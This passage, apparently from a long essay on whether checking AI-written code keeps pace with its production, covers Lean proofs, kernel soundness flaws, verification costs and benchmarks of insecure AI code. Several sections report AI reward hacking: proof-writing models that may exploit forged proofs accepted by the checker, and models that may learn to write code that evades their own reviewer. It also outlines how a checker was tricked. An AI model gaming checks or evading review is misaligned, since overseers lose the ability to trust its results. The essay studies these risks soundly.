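Then decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) is ok(d) for every d, as the theorem requires, but the program never saves any space. A program that wrote every byte ten times and kept one copy of each when decompressing would also satisfy the theorem, even though it would make every file ten times as large.

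The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself. It doesn't guarantee that other programs can read lean-zip's output, or that lean-zip correctly reads theirs. The do-nothing compressor would fail at both. Further theorems cover parts of the format, such as its checksums, but de Moura cites the test suite as the evidence that the library behaves like the original zlib, and tests check only the cases they run.

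A stronger specification would define the correct output for every compressed file and require the decompressor to return exactly that output. A slow, simple program could serve as the definition. If anyone can see that the simple program follows the published format, then a proof that a fast program always gives the same output justifies equal confidence in the fast one. This specification would still not limit how much time or memory the fast program uses.

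### An attack on verified code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. The author first removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to the original C library, so the agent didn't know that anyone had verified the code. Knowing this might have led it to give up early.

The agent built versions with sanitizers, ran other analysis tools, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on old zlib vulnerabilities. It also ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library for about 19 hours. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, though it did find two flaws elsewhere.

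The first bug was in the ZIP archive parser, which had no theorems written about it. Each entry in an archive records its compressed size, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive could list a size of several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory and crash.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 bytes for its own records. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest value a 64-bit number can hold, n + 24 wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. This is the same kind of overflow as the chat server's, but in code that the proofs assume to be correct. It affected every version of Lean up to April 2026.

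Both flaws were reachable through the same missing check in the parser. Proving that the parser never requests more bytes than the archive contains would have required adding the check, which would have closed both routes in lean-zip. The runtime flaw would still have affected other Lean programs.

The absence of memory errors is impressive, but it is little evidence of what the round-trip theorem added. Lean is a memory-safe language, so its rules prevent most such errors whether or not anyone proves theorems about the program, and the agent attributed the result to Lean's type system. A fairer test of the theorem would look for wrong output, but the proof makes that test almost pointless. On data that lean-zip has compressed, a fuzzer could find wrong output only if something in the trusted base were broken.

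### Earlier attacks on verified software

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled them with different compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 compiler bugs. The developers of one compiler, CompCert, had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. The researchers found errors in CompCert's unverified parts, but none of the optimisation errors they had found in every other compiler. After about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested for which they could not find a case of incorrect compiled code.

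In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that coordinate several computers. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Most were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects a verified protocol to the network and the disk. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools. One proof, for instance, assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but real networks sometimes do. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

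The three studies support both sides of the argument about proof. Verification worked on the parts where people had applied it, but users run the whole program, and the unverified layer can still crash it.

Developers can shrink that layer, and AI agents have started to do so. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent separated the logic of a processor simulator from the code that handles files and the screen. It wrote and proved the logic in Rocq, another proof assistant, then converted it automatically into 2,848 lines of C++. The work took less than 30 minutes, and 12 hours of fuzzing produced no crash. The simulator also passed 265 tests, but an AI model had written them, and 12 hours is a short time for fuzzing.

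### How far to trust the checker

Some of the proofs that AI now produces are too long for people to read. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean. Anyone who accepts a proof of that size is relying on the statement of the theorem, which they can read, and on the software that checks the proof.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean apparently accepting a few-line proof of the theorem. The proof exploited a difference between two ways Lean can evaluate an expression. Lean can work out the answer step by step from logical definitions, or it can compile the expression to machine code, run it and trust the answer, which is much faster.

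The two ways of evaluating an expression gave different results for one low-level function, which extracts part of a string. If the requested part started at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. Trail of Bits could evaluate the same expression both ways and prove that an empty string equals "a truly marvelous proof". Any statement follows from such a contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

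A Lean command that lists every assumption behind a theorem exposed the trick, because a proof that relies on compiled code carries an extra assumption. The kernel was not at fault. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, doesn't allow proofs of this kind, and a participant in a Lean Zulip chat (2025) had already pointed out that such proofs depend on far more code than the kernel.

Trail of Bits found the flaw while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. One of Lean's developers proposed a fix for the unsafe memory access about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported the flaw, and the team accepted it within about three hours of the report. A second fix, five days after the report, made the compiled function agree with its definition. Lean includes both fixes from version 4.34.0-rc1.

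Two flaws from July were more serious because they were in the kernel. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The kernel accepted it, and the list of assumptions was empty (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, according to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a false statement and reported the cause. The developers had a fix within an hour.

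The kernel did not check one part of certain complicated type definitions. A hostile program could use this gap to make the kernel treat a value of one type as a value of another. A week earlier, Lean (2026) had published a fix for a different kernel flaw, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### What a second checker adds

Independent checkers are a defence against such flaws. Because a proof is a list of steps, someone else can write a second checker in another language, and a forged proof then has to pass both. Comparator, Lean's tool for judging proofs from untrusted authors, can use an independent checker called nanoda, according to its page on Reservoir. By November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public scoreboard, listed checkers written in languages including Rust, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX.

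Kumar's forgery also passed nanoda. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), nanoda did not have the kernel's flaw but had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Somebody else had recently reported nanoda's flaw and its developers had fixed it, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof. The second checker made the forgery harder but not impossible. A second checker gives less protection if its author copied the first one's reasoning, including any mistakes.

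A model that merely reasons badly would be very unlikely to exploit either July flaw by accident, because doing so took a program designed to deceive the kernel. Hulin's flaw also required that program to run in the same process as the kernel, but Kumar's could be exploited even when people used comparator. However, developers also use the kernel to train models, rewarding them for proofs it accepts, as *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) recommends. A model trained this way gets the same reward for a forged proof as for a real one. Brossard reports that De Moura expects more such cases and said after the Collatz forgery that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

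The damage from a flaw in a proof checker's kernel is easier to undo than the damage from a bad human review. Once the developers fix the kernel, anyone can use it to recheck the old proofs, and the ones that relied on the flaw will fail.

### How well AI writes proofs about software

AI systems have improved quickly at proving small programs correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write both code and proof from a specification. They succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language whose tools pass much of the proving to an automatic solver. By October 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* had described a system that settled every task in VERINA, a test made up of single functions. The system used a commercially available model with no extra training.

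Larger programs remain difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole projects, requiring them to write code for every function and prove every specification. The test contains 43 projects, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total.

| Test | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | Write and prove single programs in Lean | 27% |
| VERINA, 2026 | 189 tasks about single functions | All 189 proved or refuted |
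| NTP4VC, 2026 | 600 logical statements that arise in verifying programs | 597 proved or refuted |
| Ye and colleagues, 2026 | Write and prove 43 whole projects in Lean | 27 projects (63%) |

Every system failed on the same ten of the 43 projects, even when Ye and colleagues supplied the code and asked only for proofs. On the hardest ones, the best agent didn't prove a single specification. Agents tended to work on each specification separately, but a large proof needs general results that many specifications can share. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that models did worse on statements whose proofs drew on more of the surrounding project.

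When Ye and colleagues let agents write their own code, the agents sometimes avoided a difficult algorithm by writing a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is legitimate and often sensible. But if a project chose the difficult algorithm for its speed and the specification doesn't mention speed, the proof will cover a slower program. The do-nothing compressor is an extreme case of the same problem.

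### What proofs cost

For decades, proofs took too much work to be used in ordinary software. The classic example is seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers had verified by 2009. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for every line of code.

Some recent proofs have been far cheaper. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a program for reading Zstandard, a newer compression format. Its author wrote a function that builds a decoding table and asked several AI models to prove four things about it, including that the table has the right size and that every state the decoder can move to exists. The models took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, but they first had to rewrite the function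 because its style made proofs difficult. The whole decoder was ten times slower than the standard one, and the author suspects that the effort may scale badly to larger systems.

Sergey's verification of part of the Move programming language is a larger example. It checks the rules Move uses to prevent unsafe access to data, and takes 39,000 lines of Lean. According to the presentation by Lean's developers, the work took 27 working days with Claude's help, about a quarter of the estimated five to six months it would have taken without it. Claude handled routine cases and repaired proofs after changes, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas, one of which took two days.

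Better software around the model also cuts the cost. *RAIN* (2026), a system that writes Rocq proofs for existing projects, proved over 90% of the theorems in a recent project. On an older set, it did about as well as general-purpose coding agents and cost 49% less than one and 17% less than another.

### Proofs in commercial software

Microsoft has gone furthest in publishing how AI-written proofs fit into a commercial product. SymCrypt is the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company proves new parts of it correct:

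1. An AI agent helps translate a published standard into a Lean specification, following the standard's own structure so that people can compare them line by line.
2. The specification is also a program, so the team runs it on the standard's official examples to catch mistakes.
3. Engineers write fast code in Rust as usual, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean.
4. Agents prove that the translated code always gives the same results as the specification, and Lean checks the proofs.

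People spend most of their effort reviewing the specifications. When engineers change the code, the agents update the proofs, and a proof that no longer works may reveal a mistake in the change. Microsoft has finished proofs for SHA-3, which computes fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Test versions of Windows use both. Son Ho of the SymCrypt team has said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," but Microsoft doesn't publish what the work cost.

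The trusted base is larger here than in a program written entirely in Lean. It includes Aeneas, the Rust compiler, and hand-reviewed descriptions of what certain processor instructions do. For a privacy tool in its cloud service, Amazon instead converts a verified Lean program with a purpose-built translator, so it has to trust the translator but not Lean's compiler.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has also verified Cedar, the engine that decides who may access what in its customers' systems, and its own version of ML-KEM. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, a talk abstract by Kostic, Becker and colleagues, reports that the verified ML-KEM runs more than twice as fast on Amazon's processors after the team's optimisation work. The abstract doesn't mention AI-written proofs, so it is evidence that verified code can be fast, but not that AI reduced the work needed to produce it.

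### The case for routine proof

Kleppmann and de Moura argue that AI will make proof an ordinary part of writing software. Kleppmann reasons that for most programs, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, so accepting the bugs made sense. If AI makes proofs cheaper than the bugs, it will make more sense to prove the code correct. Proof also suits a model that makes mistakes, because the proof checker rejects anything invalid and the model can try again. Kleppmann imagines a time when people no longer look at AI-written code, just as they don't look at the machine code that a compiler produces.

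De Moura adds that verified components combine more reliably than tested ones. Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail when connected. If each has a proof, and the second assumes only what the first guarantees, the combination works. This matters most for long tasks, where small doubts about many components add up. Proved components don't contribute to that doubt as long as their specifications are right.

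Both writers expected more from proof checkers than the events of July justified. Kleppmann thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, and de Moura wrote that a proof "cannot be gamed". But the flaws were soon repaired, and they matter less to the argument than the condition about specifications.

### When the specification is wrong

Kleppmann and de Moura agree that writing the specification will become the hard part. Kleppmann calls this progress, since writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. The objection is that a proof can't show that the specification itself is right. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a set of 581 exercises in writing specifications, distinguishes specifications that are too strong from those that are too weak. Correct code can't meet a specification that is too strong, so somebody will notice when the proof fails. If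 the specification is too weak, the checker may accept a wrong program with no sign of a problem.

Experts make these mistakes too. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in their test by hand, but they also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that the supplied code was wrong. The agents found several errors that the reviewers had missed. This method catches specifications that contradict themselves or the code, but not ones that are too weak, because the code satisfies them.

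A dispute in cryptography shows how an error in a specification might go unnoticed. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that a formal specification of ML-KEM by the company Cryspen computed a different function from the official standard. A finished proof would then have certified the wrong function. The specification had allegedly been wrong since its first version in August 2024, and nobody noticed because the project had set its tools to accept the relevant proof without checking it. These claims come from one side of the dispute. Running the specification on official examples, as Microsoft does, would probably catch such an error because the outputs would not match.

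AI can help write specifications, but it makes mistakes. Engineers use formal models of how a system behaves to search for errors in its design. *Specula* (2026) reports that formal models written by AI often describe the software wrongly, for example by including steps that the real program can't take or by oversimplifying what happens when several things run at once. An agent that checks such a model may prove something that isn't true of the real program.

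*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes two gaps that no proof can close: one between what people want and what the specification requires, and one between the real world and the proof's assumptions about it, such as that a network never delivers a message twice. The paper argues that in systems that keep changing, nobody can certify that either gap is closed for good. People have to watch the software in use and correct the specification when it turns out to be wrong.

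How much this matters depends on the program. The best results so far are for compression, cryptography and similar software, where a committee had already spent years specifying exactly what the program should do. An agent can work from that standard, and a reviewer can check the agent's translation against it. The payroll program has no such standard, and its overtime rules may be spread across a contract, a law and the memory of somebody in the accounts department. An agent could prove that the program always rounds payments down to the nearest cent, but employees could still be underpaid because the contract requires rounding up.

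## Whether checking keeps pace with the writing of code

In November 2026 somebody published a version of curl that AI agents had rewritten in Rust. The agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, and the people behind the rewrite say it cost $8,600, or about 2.5 cents a line. At that price people will write far more code. The argument for cheap checking therefore depends on its fourth premise, that the gains in finding flaws carry over to ordinary AI-written code and grow as fast as the output of that code.

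### A model of the flaws that slip through

A simple formula gives the number of flaws that get past a checker:

flaws missed = lines written × flaws per line × (1 − recall)

Suppose a company writes 100,000 lines of code a month with one flaw in every 1,000 lines, and its checker has a recall of 80%. The checker finds 80 of the 100 flaws and misses 20. If output doubles and nothing else changes, it misses 40. To miss only 20 again, it must find 180 of the 200 flaws, a recall of 90%. If output doubles again, the required recall is 95%, and at ten times the original output it is 98%.

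A company with twice as much software might reasonably accept twice as many flaws, but someone who needs all of an agent's work to be right can't accept ten times as many flaws because the task is ten times as long.

The formula leaves out people's time. Somebody has to decide whether each reported flaw is real, whether it matters and what to do about it:

hours of decisions = (flaws found ÷ precision) × hours per report

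If the company's checker has a precision of 80% and each report takes half an hour, the numbers work out as follows.

| Situation | Flaws written | Recall | Flaws missed | Reports | Hours of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 100 | 80% | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Twice the code | 200 | 80% | 40 | 200 | 100 |
| Twice the code, better checker | 200 | 90% | 20 | 225 | 112.5 |
| Twice the code, half the flaws per line | 100 | 80% | 20 | 100 | 50 |

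The better checker keeps the number of missed flaws at 20, but people must spend more than twice as many hours making decisions. Writing code with fewer flaws also keeps the number at 20, without the extra hours. AI can also shorten the half hour by reproducing and repairing flaws itself, though people still have to catch its wrong repairs.

### One capability or two

Trębacz and colleagues expect writing and checking to improve in parallel, because the same model does both jobs at OpenAI. For example, a model that has learned that a program must check a length before copying data can both write that check and detect when it is missing. If a new model halved both the flaws per line and the share of flaws missed, the company could write twice as much code and the number of missed flaws would still halve, say from 20 to 10.

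AI's abilities to write and check code may improve at different rates. An agent can get a program working by finding one approach that passes the tests, whereas a checker has to consider every input and everything the tests leave out.

Alignment researchers have long argued about whether checking is easier than producing in general. Many believe it is, since confirming that a password works is easier than guessing it. John Wentworth objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that this belief comes from thinking about problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that stops, but Turing showed that no method can determine for every program whether it will.

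Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that nobody needs to judge every program. A buyer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Wentworth worried about an adversary who looks for work that will fool the buyer. Christiano expected that someone else could point out the trick.

They disagree less about software. Christiano concedes that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But a correct claim that some code has a security problem is usually easy to verify, and AI systems can supply such claims. Christiano also looked at results from a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour behind innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once someone pointed it out.

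The crashing inputs of 2025 and 2026 support Christiano on this point. However, another participant in the discussion pointed out that if people fix each problem an AI system reports and then ask for the next, they still need a reason to trust the code when the reports stop. In August 2026, two AI tools had nothing left to report about curl, and a third then found six more vulnerabilities.

Paying only 2.5 cents a line makes it more practical for a buyer to keep rejecting code until it is simple enough to follow or comes with a proof. According to Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI's ability to produce verified software appears to be catching up with its ability to produce ordinary software. But the buyer still has to state what the proof should establish. In a comment on his later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth imagines receiving a large piece of C code from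 a contractor and argues that expressing what he wanted in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code.

Checking code can be expensive even if it is always easier than writing it, because a machine may now do the writing while a person still does the checking. Suppose a developer who costs $60 an hour can write 20 lines an hour or check 200. Checking is then ten times easier than writing, but it still costs 30 cents a line, which is 12 times what the agents' code cost. At that rate, checking the whole Rust version of curl would cost about $102,000.

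### What the Rust rewrite shows about cheap code

Stenberg, who counted the lines, says that writing code once was never the difficult part. The agents also had much better material to work from than most long tasks provide. Models have trained on curl's code for years, its documentation is thorough, and thousands of test cases check its behaviour. Stenberg says that curl's developers had in effect written a perfect specification for the rewrite.

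While the agents worked, curl's developers merged more than 300 changes, including just over 200 bug fixes that the rewrite lacks. The $8,600 doesn't cover repairs like these, which somebody has to keep making for as long as people use the software.

The existing tests are also a poor guide to security, because curl passed them while it still contained the vulnerabilities that people found in 2026. A memory-safe language would not have prevented most of those, so a Rust version with the same logic would have had them too. The agents may have corrected some mistakes while translating and added others. The many scans of the C code can't show whether they did, so much of the checking would have to be repeated on the Rust code.

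The rewrite is an extreme case, but agents also write a large share of ordinary code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work, and Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code.

### Flaws in AI-written code

Nobody has a reliable figure for flaws per line in AI-written code, because studies choose very different code and look for different flaws. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better. Another study it cites found a detectable weakness in about 12% of 7,703 GitHub files whose authors credited AI tools.

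Neither figure shows whether people would have done better. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares code probably written by AI with similar code written by people and finds that the difference in security depends on the programming language. The study covers code that projects had accepted, so it may leave out the worst of what AI writes.

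In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when nobody mentions security. They started with 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one. Agents had to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project from a description of what it should do. For example, one vulnerability had let attackers add their own commands to the one a program used to attach a disk. The description covered what the program's command had to do but not how to run it safely. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether the old attack still succeeded.

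Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that worked and was secure in 25.1% of the 450 tasks. Wu and colleagues also gave four other models the tasks a second time, adding one sentence that asked for secure code.

| Model | Code works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
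| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

These results show that passing functional tests is weak evidence that code is secure. The reminder helped three of the models a great deal, so part of the problem is that agents don't apply what they know. The results don't mean that three quarters of AI-written code is insecure, because every task concerns a place where real developers had already made a dangerous mistake, and the selection favoured vulnerabilities with complicated fixes. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts also found that some models often reproduced the original code from memory, including its vulnerability.

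Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. Sun and colleagues took real C and C++ projects, removed code from a place that had once contained a memory error, and asked agents to write the missing code. They prepared two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. On average, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

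The experiment used only 20 such pairs, chosen because the project contained similar code. Such cases aren't rare, though, since 253 of the 804 known flaws the researchers considered had similar-looking code elsewhere in the project. The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, in which agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

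The number of flaws per line therefore depends partly on earlier checking, because a missed flaw can serve as an example for new ones until it is repaired. The large searches of old code in 2026 may have made later AI-written code somewhat safer. But agents don't reliably learn to avoid a mistake by repairing it. *PRECEPT* (2026) reports that agents that fix a vulnerability often introduce another of the same type in a later session.

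### AI reviewers and AI-written code

OpenAI's automatic reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by the company's coding agent, Codex. Developers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both.

The two percentages are closer to measures of precision than of recall, because a flaw that the reviewer misses produces no comment. Trębacz and colleagues also measured recall, using issues that people had already confirmed. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of these issues in human-written code, and with less compute per review, its recall fell faster on AI-written code. If recall were 80% for human-written code and 70% for AI-written code, a company that switched completely to AI-written code would miss 30 of every 100 flaws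 instead of 20, even if it produced no more code than before.

These results are from 2025, and OpenAI's models have improved since. Trębacz and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, which is the outcome that matters most. They are watching for signs that the model has learned to write code that avoids its own checks, but acknowledge that there is no clean way to measure this.

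Sun and colleagues tested agents running more recent models on their own mistakes. When asked to review vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time on average. Asked separately why they had written the code that way, they attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. The agents had apparently known enough to avoid many of these flaws, and a second look could catch them. But the researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so the test doesn't show how often the agents would wrongly flag sound code.

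A model's review of its own code helps less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports archives of YAML files, a common format for settings. Its code read the files with a library's default function, which lets a file's author choose what kinds of objects the program creates. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks, found and fixed an unrelated error, and passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both used the library's safe alternative, so either might have noticed the mistake in a review.

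Together, the six models in that study wrote working, secure code for 198 tasks, while the best single model did so for 113. This suggests that a reviewing model from another company would catch some flaws that the writer's own model misses, although Wu and colleagues tested writing, not reviewing. Using several models also has limits, because all six failed at the other 252 tasks.

Agents do worse when they have to find a flaw and also repair it without breaking anything. *SecProbe* (2026) gave them 353 vulnerable programs, and no agent fully repaired more than 30%. The best average score was 76 out of 100, which means many repairs were partly right.

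### Judging whether the work is what somebody wanted

Some of the skills an agent uses to find vulnerabilities, such as navigating a large program, building it and running tests, also help it look for any other kind of bug. OpenAI's reviewer already comments on ordinary changes, and developers act on about half of its comments. In curl, AI systems have been better at reporting ordinary bugs than at deciding which of them are vulnerabilities.

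A standard for judging the work does not carry over in the same way, even from one kind of security flaw to another. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the six models together produced working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts when the danger was a memory error, 18.3% when the code had to control who could do what, and 0.7% when it had to withhold certain information. The right choice of what to withhold depends on the program and its users, unlike the rule against memory errors. Reminding the models to write secure code barely helped when the code had to withhold information.

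Ordinary tasks often depend on wishes that nobody has written down. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add refunds. The agent works for a day and writes code that sends every refund to the customer's card. The owner wanted to give store credit after 30 days but never said so. The code doesn't crash, violates no standard and passes the agent's tests. A second model that reads the same request can't know the code is wrong. At best it can notice that the request doesn't specify what form refunds should take and ask the owner, who then has another decision to make.

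Trębacz and colleagues encountered the same problem. When they train a model to write code, their automatic checks can use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the developer wants. A reviewer in daily use often has only an incomplete description of the task, and must avoid making claims about the developer's intentions that it can't support.

Finding out later that something went wrong may not help much either. Wentworth gives the example of 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is wrong. When the product fails, the worker who made one of the connectors can't tell whether it caused the failure. Problems in a long software task are easier to trace in one respect, since people can usually run a program many times. But if the shop's income falls after an agent has changed 100 things, the owner may have similar trouble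 finding the cause.

### The people who decide

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that progress in software security had until recently been limited by how fast people could find vulnerabilities, but was now limited by how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them. Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. In November, Anthropic still knew of no patch for most of the findings it had reported.

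curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. Within days they felt relieved, Stenberg writes, and they went back to reviewing proposed features and improving the documentation, work that the reports had been pushing aside. Some ordinary bug reports piled up, but the team later cleared them. Stenberg thinks the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long time. He didn't yet know whether it had helped attackers, though he would be surprised if it had.

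The relief was temporary, and by late October all of curl's key maintainers felt overloaded, according to Stenberg. The team began asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Each report still takes as much work, and attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix reaches users. The maintainers had also discussed dismissing all low-severity reports, but instead made the criteria for accepting them stricter. When Anthropic's scanner delivered its 45 findings in November, Stenberg spread them over several days to ease the team's workload. The same delivery included 23 ordinary bugs that nobody had yet analysed when he described the results.

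Some of this burden is avoidable. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are now hundreds of lines long and often repetitive, and he finds them much easier to handle when a person has added a short explanation at the top. The companies that find flaws can also help repair them, as AISLE's employees have done by contributing several dozen changes to curl.

Paid teams can handle more reports than volunteers can. Anthropic says businesses used its Claude Security product to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the speed largely to businesses repairing their own code, without having to go through volunteer maintainers. A company that checks its agents' new code has the same advantage, and the person who requested the work is often available to explain it. But that person will tend to get more questions as the amount of code grows.

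### Code that people can't follow

Deciding whether a report matters requires understanding the code. Mozilla warns that AI-written programs might become too hard for people to understand. In the model, this would increase the number of flaws per line, lower recall, and make each decision take longer.

Mozilla presents this as a risk and offers no evidence that it has happened. The Rust version of curl suggests how it could. It does much the same job as the original with 84% more lines. Line counts are a poor way to compare complexity across languages, and Rust's rules make some kinds of reasoning about code easier. But curl's maintainers are not Rust experts and did not write this version. If someone reported a flaw in it, the person handling the report might find that nobody knew why the code worked the way it did.

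Mozilla considers it essential to keep software understandable, especially browsers and operating systems. Developers can enforce this by sending back any code they can't follow, as Christiano's reply to Wentworth suggests. For code without a proof, they could then accept new work only as fast as people can read it.
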